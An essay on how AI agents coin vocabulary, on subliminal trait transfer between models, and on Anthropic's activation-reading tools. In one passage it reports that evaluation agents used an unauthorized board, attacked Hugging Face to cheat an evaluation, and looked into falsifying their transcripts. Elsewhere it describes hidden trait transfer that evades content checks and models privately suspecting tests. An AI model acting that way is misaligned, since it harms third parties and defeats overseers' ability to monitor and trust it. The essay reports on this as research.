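GibberLink, a February 2025 demonstration, became famous through a video of two voice agents on a call. One asks about a hotel for a wedding. The hotel's agent says it is also an AI assistant and offers to switch to "Gibberlink mode", and the two continue in rapid beeps. The software engineers Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built the system at a hackathon in London. They had instructed the agents to switch once both had identified each other as AIs and agreed to switch.

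The beeps come from ggwave, a free program by Georgi Gerganov that sends data as sound. It takes a language model's text and splits each character's code into two four-bit halves. Each half has one of 16 values, and each value has its own tone. The letter "H", for example, has the code 72, or 0100 1000 in binary, so its halves are 4 and 8. The program plays six tones at once, enough for three characters. At the other end, the same program turns the tones back into text, which the video shows on screen.

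The language models in GibberLink read and write English throughout and never handle the tones. The tones are not much faster than speech. The program sends 8 to 16 characters a second, and a person speaking 150 words a minute gets through about 15. The tones save computing because neither agent has to generate or recognize a voice. Like two banking computers that exchange records in a binary format, the agents use a code that people designed and that anyone with the program can decode.

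### Emergence World

Agents in Emergence World, a simulation built by the New York AI company Emergence, used expressions that no one had designed. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergence World* that most tests of AI agents, like exams, end within minutes or hours and miss habits that take weeks to form. Their agents operate in a simulated town with real weather and news, and have more than 120 tools.

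The expressions that made the news came from the second series of runs, which is described in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), an anonymous blog post. Eighty agents ran in eight towns for 16 days. Seven towns each used a single model, and the eighth used a mix of them. The agents had a currency, a central bank and a reputation system, and could vote to change their constitution. Nobody told them to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

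| Expression | Agents that used it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| the ledger remembers | Mistral | what you do here is on record and will affect your reputation |
| name-first | Claude | putting your own name to a claim, and so taking responsibility for it |
| clean null | OpenAI | a verified absence of any signal, which counts as evidence |
| cold read | the mixed town | a check by someone with no stake in the result |
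| forge-smith | DeepSeek | an agent that builds tools for others |

The agents used the phrase "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times. It was almost literally true, because the town kept records of reputation. Other messages were harder to follow, such as a Claude agent's description of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" were independent reviewers, so the paper had been through three reviews and improved after each.

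Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London, read some of the transcripts for the *Guardian*. According to SmarterArticles, he compared them to *Finnegans Wake* and the Irish novelist Flann O'Brien and found a mixture of "poetic language, technical language and standard metaphor". *Finnegans Wake* is a fair comparison for the machine-code scenario. Most readers can't follow James Joyce's novel, but he built it from human languages, and scholars have annotated it almost line by line. Thorne (2026), in *LANGUAGE AND INNOVATION*, later asked ChatGPT about the examples. It replied that people might lose the ability to interpret such agents as their conventions became more complex. That worry is reasonable, but ChatGPT was summarizing the report and had no evidence of its own.

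The headlines went much further. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Panic as Advanced AI Systems Develop a Chilling 'Secret' Language* (2026) also claimed that people could no longer decode the language, but the summary below it mentions only shorthand, new vocabulary and shared meanings. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reported that up to half of the agents' messages had become unintelligible.

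SmarterArticles reports that human reviewers could not follow about 55 per cent of the Gemini agents' messages, 50 per cent of the OpenAI agents', over 40 per cent of the Claude agents' and 20 per cent of the DeepSeek agents'. These numbers are for the first days of the runs, when the agents had had little time to develop shared conventions, so much of the difficulty probably came from the way the models write. The Mistral agents, which produced the most famous expression, remained mostly readable. A useful comparison would be how many messages the same reviewers could follow in the internal chat of a hospital or a trading firm.

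Some of the obscure messages may not have had a definite meaning. A DeepSeek agent wrote that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage is a charge for holding on to an asset and "ghosted" is ordinary slang, but these definitions do not establish what the valve was. The physicist Andrea Baronchelli, who studies how groups develop conventions, commented on the transcripts a day after the *Guardian* article. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, writes that some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and others used jargon that did not clearly refer to anything. He found no demonstration that the agents had invented an entirely new language or were deliberately hiding their conversations. Emergence had run each town only once, so nobody could tell how reliably such expressions would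 recur.

*AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) summarizes a Northeastern University report in which linguists found that agents used less slang of their own in groups that mixed different models. Copies of one model have the same habits of phrasing, so one copy's metaphor is probably easy for the others to adopt. An agent built on another company's model shares fewer of those habits, so it probably has more trouble with the metaphor, as a human reader would.

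### Names in 2.56 million messages

Three months later, Baronchelli and colleagues (2026) published a much larger study, *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, which tracked newly coined names across 2,557,395 messages by 44,845 agents or accounts. The messages came from eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds (simple maps divided into squares), and Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. The towns match those of Emergence World in number and size, and the phrase "clean null" appears in both accounts, so the two studies probably overlap and should not count as independent evidence.

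Agents coined many names in every setting, but few became shared. Agents were more likely to adopt a name if they had been exposed to it, and adoption was highest near the agent that had coined it. In the towns and on Moltbook, they adopted shorter names more often. Chaabouni and her colleagues found the reverse in networks that started without a language, which gave their most common inputs the longest messages. The difference may arise because models trained on human writing have seen many abbreviations and nicknames.

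The names that spread across a town within hours were mostly for tools and proposals. In one town, the agents coined a burst of names after trying to write outside their simulation. Baronchelli adds that agents could put tools they had built to a vote. If the town approved a tool, its name became a command that everyone there could use. Of 50 such tools, 29 had at least eight users in a town of ten. Much the same happens when a programmer names a function and colleagues start to use it.

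"Clean null" changed in a similar way. In one town it meant that someone had properly tested a claim and found no effect. An agent then made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a tool for grading claims, so its exact meaning came to depend on what the tool accepted as a proper test. An outsider who understood the phrase in conversation could still misread the tool's results.

Moltbook is the least controlled of the three settings. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, roughly 88 each. An owner can tell an agent what to post, so people may have coined some of the names. About half of the widely adopted names from the site's first two weeks reappeared in April or later, which suggests that the vocabulary lasts. However, *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) compares Moltbook with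 eight Reddit communities and concludes that words on Moltbook persist without their meanings becoming fixed.

Because open-ended settings leave so much uncontrolled, Baronchelli and colleagues also ran experiments based on the naming game, in which members of a group meet in pairs and try to use the same name for something. In 2015, Baronchelli and Damon Centola had paid people when they and a partner gave the same name to a face. When anyone could meet anyone, the group eventually settled on one name, though no one could see what the whole group was doing. Groups of language models later also settled on one name, and they developed biases that the models did not have individually.

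In the new experiments, populations of ten agents played a guessing game with six objects with no distinguishing features. Agents built on Qwen, a family of Chinese models, called the objects "red", "green" and so on, although they had no information about colour. In a follow-up with 20 new populations, two agents from the same population used the same word for an object 63 per cent of the time in the last 20 rounds, compared with 16 per cent for agents from different populations.

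Since the objects were identical, no object in one population naturally corresponded to a particular object in another, so the researchers paired them in whatever way gave the most agreement. If two populations had used the same six words in a different order, this pairing would have lined them up, and agreement would have been about as high as within a population. Agreement between populations was only 16 per cent, so they must largely have settled on different words. Even within a population, agents disagreed more than a third of the time, so the conventions were far from complete.

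As in the signalling game with the cup and the key, any assignment of words to these featureless objects works equally well. If one of the objects had been red, pretraining would have made the agents much more likely from the start to call it "red". The result shows that agents can give ordinary words arbitrary meanings when the usual meanings don't help, but it provides little evidence about how often they would do so when the usual meanings work.

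### Recovering a meaning from use

The agents in these towns ran on models whose parameters did not change during the simulation, so a convention could survive only in the messages, files and stored memories that the agents read. People can read those too, and an agent that encounters "cold read" for the first time has to work out its meaning from the same material.

To work out what agents mean by a phrase, a reader can start with its earliest uses. In Baronchelli's account, one agent introduced an expression, others adopted it, and they soon used it without explanation, so a reader who opens the log on the last day will see only the unexplained uses. If the early messages don't make the meaning clear, the reader can compare the situations in which agents use the phrase, much as Andreas and colleagues did with the vectors their simulated cars exchanged.

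Suppose that a reader has two guesses about "clean null". Guess A is that someone tested a claim and found no effect, and guess B is that no one has tested it yet. To take invented figures, 90 per cent of uses would come right after a completed test if A is correct, and 10 per cent if B is. If a reader then finds n separate uses, all after completed tests,

odds of A against B = starting odds × (0.9 / 0.1)ⁿ

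Three such uses multiply the odds by 729. Uses copied from one another would count for less, because they aren't separate evidence. The reader can then check the favoured guess by predicting what agents will do after the next "clean null", for example that they will drop the claim instead of scheduling a test.

Working out what the agents mean by a name requires a record of what they did as well as what they wrote. It also takes time, and an automated monitor that looks at one message at a time would have neither the early explanations nor the later actions. A rare name may have too few uses to decide between similar guesses. Once a name is part of a tool, as with CLEAN_NULL, the reader has to look at the tool's code.

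Agents under more pressure might move further from English. Elias Stengel-Eskin, Simon Kirby and Hale Sirin present early results from a project on this question in Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026). Their platform, GlossoGen, is part of a programme to study how groups of agents communicate in complex, high-pressure environments.

### Subliminal learning

Observing how agents use a word can reveal its meaning only if the word has a use. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports a way for one model to influence another that doesn't depend on words having a use.

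The experiments involve two copies of a model, a teacher and a student. In the best-known one, the researchers instructed the teacher, a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls. They then gave it a few numbers at a time and had it continue the sequence. They discarded any response that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and trained the student on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher with no instruction about owls did not have this effect.

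Harmful traits passed to students in the same way. Another teacher had been trained on insecure computer code, which can make a model give hostile answers to unrelated questions. The researchers also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its sequences. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to neutral questions nearly 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students trained on an ordinary model's numbers. Traits also passed through computer code and through written solutions to mathematics problems.

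Several results count against the idea that the numbers are a cipher that spells out "owl". Models asked to inspect the data could not reliably detect the trait. Putting the sequences in a model's prompt, instead of training it on them, did not pass on the preference. The effect also largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different models, except for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same parameters.

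A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let d be the small change in parameters that turned the shared starting model into the teacher. For any given input, this changes the output by about J d, where J is a matrix that records how strongly each parameter affects each part of the output. If the student starts from the same parameters and takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its own change is

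u = η Jᵀ J d

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes entry by entry and add up the products:

u · d = η ‖J d‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer. This holds for any input, including a request for numbers, and d includes whatever gave the teacher its trait. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is different and the result can have either sign.

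Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. Their proof covers a single small step, so it does not explain the size of the effect, and it does not directly cover the owl teacher, which had an instruction instead of changed parameters. They also tested the idea on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. They trained a student on meaningless noise to copy only those teacher outputs that do not stand for digits. When the student had the same starting parameters as the teacher, it then recognized more than half of real digits, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

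People therefore cannot translate the numbers as they can translate "cold read". Nothing suggests that a particular number stands for owls, and the student does not read a message. A safeguard that checks for odd wording would not flag the data. But the effect requires training a closely related model, so it is unsuitable for a conversation between agents in a simulated town. It matters more to developers, who often train new models on text that earlier ones wrote. These developers have to track which model produced the text, because checking its content is not enough.

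### Microsoft's warning about neuralese

On 8 December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for urgent action on AI safety. In *AI safety can't wait*, Smith (2026) wrote that AI systems had defied instructions during the year and that their capabilities may soon outpace human oversight. In *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*, Scribner (2026) reported this as a warning that agents already talk to each other in a language of their own. Scribner noted that Smith did not say which agents do this or how common it is.

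The passage about hidden thinking that Scribner quotes from Smith is narrower. It describes models that increasingly reason internally without writing out their steps, a concern OpenAI's Astra had raised in September. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own AI models forbids them to use neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems, because "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it".

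Baronchelli replied the same day. He agrees with Microsoft that overseers need independent evidence of what agents do, because a model can report one thing and do another. But he points out that "neuralese" does not usually cover human-readable words whose meanings agents have settled among themselves. Extending a ban to those words would be hard, because agents that build tools have to name them, and a rule against new names would also forbid many of the names that keep ordinary technical writing short enough to read.

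Agents can do a lot in readable text, as one of Microsoft's own examples shows. In July 2026, agents taking part in OpenAI's evaluations found a message board they could share. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there without authorization, according to an investigation by the evaluation group METR. Some planned and carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, hoping to cheat on an evaluation. Some recognized that the attack was wrong and outside their task but joined because it seemed useful to the group. Agents also looked into how to falsify or delete their own transcripts.

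The agents also coined names on the board. After one agent used RESETWATCH in a message about a reset, another built a system of that name to record when their environment was reset. Agents wrote HOLD or VETO to try to pause or block actions that affected shared equipment. In Baronchelli's view, such conventions helped the agents organize the attack but did not cause it. Anyone who reads English can guess roughly what HOLD means, but an investigator has to check what the other agents did after reading it to find out whether it was a request or an order.

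## Translating activations into words

The logs of agents' message board record what they wrote and did, but a model's activations are only lists of numbers. Until recently, researchers mostly had to study them one feature at a time. In 2026 Anthropic published two tools that put an activation into words directly. Natural language autoencoders, published in May, describe it in a few short snippets of text. The Jacobian lens, published in July, gives a ranked list of single words. Both have revealed things that models had not written down, but the autoencoders' text contains many false statements, and the lens covers only a small part of each activation.

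An earlier tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as which language a text is in. It learns from activations whose content researchers already know, for example because they come from a model instructed to talk about quantum mechanics. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10 per cent. Questions can also suggest their own answers, and they are only useful if someone thinks to ask them.

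### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where the vector for a word would normally go. It replies with four or five snippets of text. The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to produce the original activation. Training makes the average error as small as possible:

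loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the text, and AR(z) is the reconstruction of h from that text. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. Anthropic therefore counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

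FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15 (invented figures), the score would be 0.7.

Training could not start from plain copies of the model, because the verbalizer had never processed a middle-layer activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a summarization task. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there in order to predict the next words. For a passage on Korean court history that broke off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", Claude noted the unfinished name and the formal style of a historical chronicle. The verbalizer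 learned to produce such summaries from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. At this stage the verbalizer was imitating informed guesses, since Claude had written the summaries without seeing the activations.

The verbalizer was then trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote several descriptions of each activation and received a higher reward for those that led to a smaller reconstruction error. At the same time, the reconstructor took an ordinary training step towards the correct activation. By the end of training, the autoencoders for three Claude models had reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

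The method requires a lot of computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Each autoencoder also reads activations from only one layer.

### Why the descriptions stay in English

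Nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable. Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor together is a signalling game, in which any code they share earns the full reward. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

The descriptions stay in English because the warm start gives both networks an English code and a KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that with enough training the networks would probably still develop a private code, though they have not seen this happen.

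The researchers tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly, and the gap between the original and altered descriptions did not widen during training. If the reconstructor had relied on particular English wordings, the French translation should have lowered the FVE sharply.

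Smaller systems have done worse. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained autoencoders on artificial stories and market scenes built from templates, so that the correct content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor came to depend on false wording as a private code. A second reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer could make little use of this wording, although it could still use the true claims.

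In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, Denamganaï (2026) looked for private conventions in two autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The paper found them in the autoencoder for Google's Gemma but not in the one for Qwen. Gemma's own reconstructor recovered activations from the descriptions more accurately than an outside reconstructor did.

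### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The autoencoder's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. This fits earlier research, which found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its rhyme before it starts the second line.

To test whether this mattered, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the results,

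Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

is a direction that should lead from rabbits to mice. They added it to the model's real activation at the line break:

h → h + α ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With a large enough α, Opus stopped writing "rabbit" and wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit succeeded about half the time. Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text, Opus did not change its rhyme at all, possibly because the plan has most of its effect at a different layer.

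An obvious weakness of the mouse experiment is that adding a "mouse" direction might simply make the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, a system prompt hinted that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers then edited the description so that even numbers were penalized, and added the resulting direction at a single token of the prompt. Opus gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not mention them. The researchers regard this as evidence that the description captured a belief. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the activation affects the choice, but point out that a representation of the instructions would respond to the edit in the same way. The behaviour was also fragile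 and did not recur when the researchers used Anthropic's public service.

The most convincing case has supporting evidence from outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept mentioning that language long before the model wrote any of it, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. It is hard to think of a question for an activation oracle that would have led them to these examples.

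Anthropic also uses the descriptions to check whether a model suspects it is being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions from more than 5 per cent of transcripts mentioned a test, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned one in its written output. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the percentage. Šekrst and Geld object that any internal state that responds to artificial-looking prompts would produce the same results, whether or not it is a belief about being tested.

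### Confabulated details

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) illustrate confabulation in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* with an autoencoder's description of an activation. The activation comes from a passage that gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description is correctly about a person's real name, but every name in it is invented. It gives his full name first as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell, and his last name as Scott Gellell.

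Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in the Opus 4.6 autoencoder. Claims about the theme of a text were more often right than claims about specific details, and false claims were usually still related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for repeated themes and checking anything important by another method.

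Training may not remove false claims, even though they should not help the reconstructor. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Dingeto tested this more directly on the released Qwen autoencoder by changing 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of them. This is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7 per cent.

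Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but broke down when Dingeto masked the content words. The score evidently depends mostly on the text's general subject. Many of the specifics were probably never in the activation, since a separate probe recovered them about a third as accurately as it did the gist.

Researchers disagree about whether training makes confabulation worse. In Anthropic's models, the rate stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models and found that a combined measure of unsupported claims and bad writing rose along with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. For the four autoencoders Anthropic had released for open models, the text contradicted or did not support more than 75 per cent of the claims.

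The descriptions were still useful. Even when every name in a description is invented, it can make clear what kind of passage it describes. A language model given only a description from one of these four answered simple questions about the text correctly 79 to 86 per cent of the time and picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to make a single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that narrows this down to east or west is informative, but the average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the best single guess doesn't improve and the description scores no higher. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation to clean up using the description. If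 the blurred copy could be north or east, the same description now shows that it is east. In tests on three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness while confabulation increased less.

The nearest thing to a reply from Anthropic is *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026); Mossing also worked on the original paper. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded claims that a language model judged true and penalized those it judged false. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout made them vague and hedged. The judge can check only claims about the text, so the extra reward does not directly correct false claims about the model's own reasoning.

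Bazzani and Mossing also found that a higher FVE can come with less useful descriptions. In one test, a small Qwen model had to answer mathematics problems immediately, and the descriptions were supposed to reveal a plausible method. The descriptions got better at this early in training and then worse, while the reconstruction kept improving.

Their strongest evidence for the method involves information that a model encodes but cannot report. They asked the same Qwen model when a book was written, how old a blogger was, and what a student's native language was. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the texts themselves. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was even more accurate from the texts alone, so the advantage of using descriptions may be smaller for the models people most want to inspect.

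### A good reconstruction and a true description

Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can identify an activation without describing it. Similarly, a fingerprint can identify one person among millions without revealing what that person is doing.

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that the verbalizer's text means what it appears to mean. Suppose the verbalizer writes "king" wherever it would have written "queen", and vice versa, and the reconstructor swaps the two words back before it reads the text. Every reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but a person who takes the words in their usual sense now gets every king and queen wrong. The same argument works for any consistent exchange of words.

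The warm start makes such a wholesale exchange unlikely in practice, but it does not ensure accuracy. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately used false summaries for the warm start. The finished autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, but only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible.

Denamganaï also measured how well a reader can use the descriptions to tell truth from falsehood. For each of nearly 100 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight rivals that changed one or two details. Another language model then had to pick the true account. The score is the share of the distance from an uninformed choice to a perfect one that the evidence covers:

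gain = (score with the right evidence − score with another conversation's evidence) / (1 − score with another conversation's evidence)

The gain was 12 per cent for Qwen and about 25 per cent for Gemma with the autoencoder's descriptions, compared with 92 to 100 per cent with the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from. Other tools did no better on the harder task. An activation oracle gained 19 per cent and the logit lens at most 7, though the oracle received only a general request to describe the text, which it was not trained to handle.

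A reader can learn facts about a conversation by reading it, so the descriptions would be more valuable for facts about the model's own processing, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused its answer. Denamganaï found that a simple probe could detect this in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens reads an intermediate layer as if the remaining layers did nothing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* replaces those layers with an average of what they do. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

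J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over 1,000 prompts, all positions t in them, and all positions t′ from t onwards. The expression inside the average is a Jacobian, a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final residual stream when one number at layer ℓ rises slightly. If a slope were 3 in one prompt, 1 in another and 2 in a third, the table would contain 2. A single prompt's slopes reflect what the model is doing with a concept at that moment, while the average reflects its general tendency to turn the concept into a particular word.

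To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this table and then proceed as at the last layer:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

W_U is the matrix that gives every token a score, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranking tokens are the words the activation tends to make the model say, next or later. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears among these tokens in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word.

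Every token therefore has its own direction v_i at each layer. A model has more tokens than numbers in its residual stream, so enough of these directions together could reproduce practically any activation. J-space is a stricter idea. It contains only the points that a few directions can produce with no negative weights:

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c_i ≥ 0

The researchers usually set k to 25 or less, since about 25 directions are active at once. The J-space part of an activation is the point in J-space nearest to it, and subtracting that point gives the rest of the activation.

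They compare J-space to the global workspace, which in one neuroscience theory is a small common store that many specialized brain processes use to share information. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

### Swapping and removing concepts

To test whether the model uses the word "spider" when working out its answer, the researchers measured how strongly the activation pointed along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in word 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

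Swapping the middle step, "spider", took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, "8". This suggests that the model computed "spider" before it computed the number of legs. If the direction for "spider" merely contained a little of "8", so that swapping it inserted the new answer directly, both swaps should work at the same depth.

If J-space works as a common store, a single swap should also change the answers to many different questions. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answers for China. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions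 for them.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. In the most severe version, Sonnet 4.5 answered almost none of the questions with a middle step. It still did about as well as usual at multiple-choice questions and at judging whether a text was positive or negative. Its summaries, translations and sonnets were much worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

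A model can use some knowledge without passing it through J-space. The model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed the word "Spanish" in both cases, but only naming the author depended on it. A word can therefore appear in the readout even if the model isn't using it for its current task.

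### Replications and limits of the lens

Anthropic published outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, contributed *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, in which he reports reproducing the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda is convinced that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory and that the lens gives access to part of it. But in some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the middle step, so the evidence there was less clear than in Claude.

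The lens takes little data to make. Nanda found that 10 short prompts seemed to be enough, and within days Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, had added lenses for ten more models. The lens may work less well on small models. In an attempt to reproduce its advantage on GPT-2, the logit lens did better at every layer tested, though a model that small may do little of the multi-step reasoning that the lens is meant to reveal.

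Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that are not there. One reason is that it has directions only for single tokens. Many models split the number 22 into two tokens, so the lens has no direction for it, though a model may well have a single representation of it. The same is true of most names and technical terms. Anthropic's researchers describe extensions for longer phrases.

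Another limit is that the readouts are noisy and mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers. Either those layers contain nothing that corresponds to words, or the lens cannot read them. To investigate, Anthropic's researchers gave the model a blend of two country names in place of one. In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it settled on one country or the other. This test does not depend on the lens, so something does seem to change where the readouts become clear. The early layers could still contain readable content, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lenses for open models, includes a variant that reportedly gives cleaner readings there.

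The researcher Pranav Viswanath combined the two Anthropic tools, using natural language autoencoders on a Llama model to read the part of concept vectors that lies outside J-space. Injecting this part affected the model even when it denied noticing anything. The result is consistent with the Spanish passage, where information the lens could not account for still shaped the output.

### What share of the activation becomes words

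Natural language autoencoders recover about 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in activations from one layer. J-space accounts for far less, at most 10 per cent beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. For vectors that represent a particular concept, it typically accounts for 6 to 7 per cent.

These figures measure how closely one list of numbers matches another, and they give most weight to the numbers that vary most. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers, one with a variance of 9 that tracks the position in the sentence and one with a variance of 1 that tracks whether the model is about to lie. A description that conveyed the position perfectly but omitted the lie would have an FVE of 0.9.

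J-space is an example of how a component's size can be a poor guide to its importance. The researchers split concept vectors into the part inside J-space, which held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the rest. They scaled both parts to the same strength and used each to try to change the item that a model said it was thinking of. The J-space part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the other part.

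The autoencoders' higher FVE also overstates how much the words convey. If a description identifies a text as a Korean court chronicle, the reconstructor can fill in much of what usually goes with such texts, including the formal style and third-person narration. This raises the FVE, but a person reading the description learns only what is written there, and many of those details may be false.

Part of the missing share of variance may be reconstruction error, and part may be ordinary information that the verbalizer left out, such as whether a hint had worked. Most of the features outside J-space seem to deal with syntax and bookkeeping, which people can describe even though no single word names them. The size of the missing share therefore does not measure how much people could never understand, or show whether any of the rest represents concepts that people lack.

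## Whether models hold concepts that people lack

Language models make it hard to tell whether machines form concepts that people lack, because the models are trained on human writing. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, is a better test case. It learned by playing against itself, without data from human games, and became far stronger than any person. If machines trained without human examples form concepts that people lack, AlphaZero should have some.

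### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search that uses the network to look ahead. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied the network alone. One of them, Vladimir Kramnik, was world champion from 2000 to 2007. They took about 100,000 positions from human games and computed the values of more than 100 concepts for each, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how safe the king is. They then trained a probe on each layer's activations z:

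estimate of the concept = w · z + b

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b, and a penalty keeps most of the weights at zero. If this simple formula predicts the concept in new positions, the layer holds the information in an accessible form.

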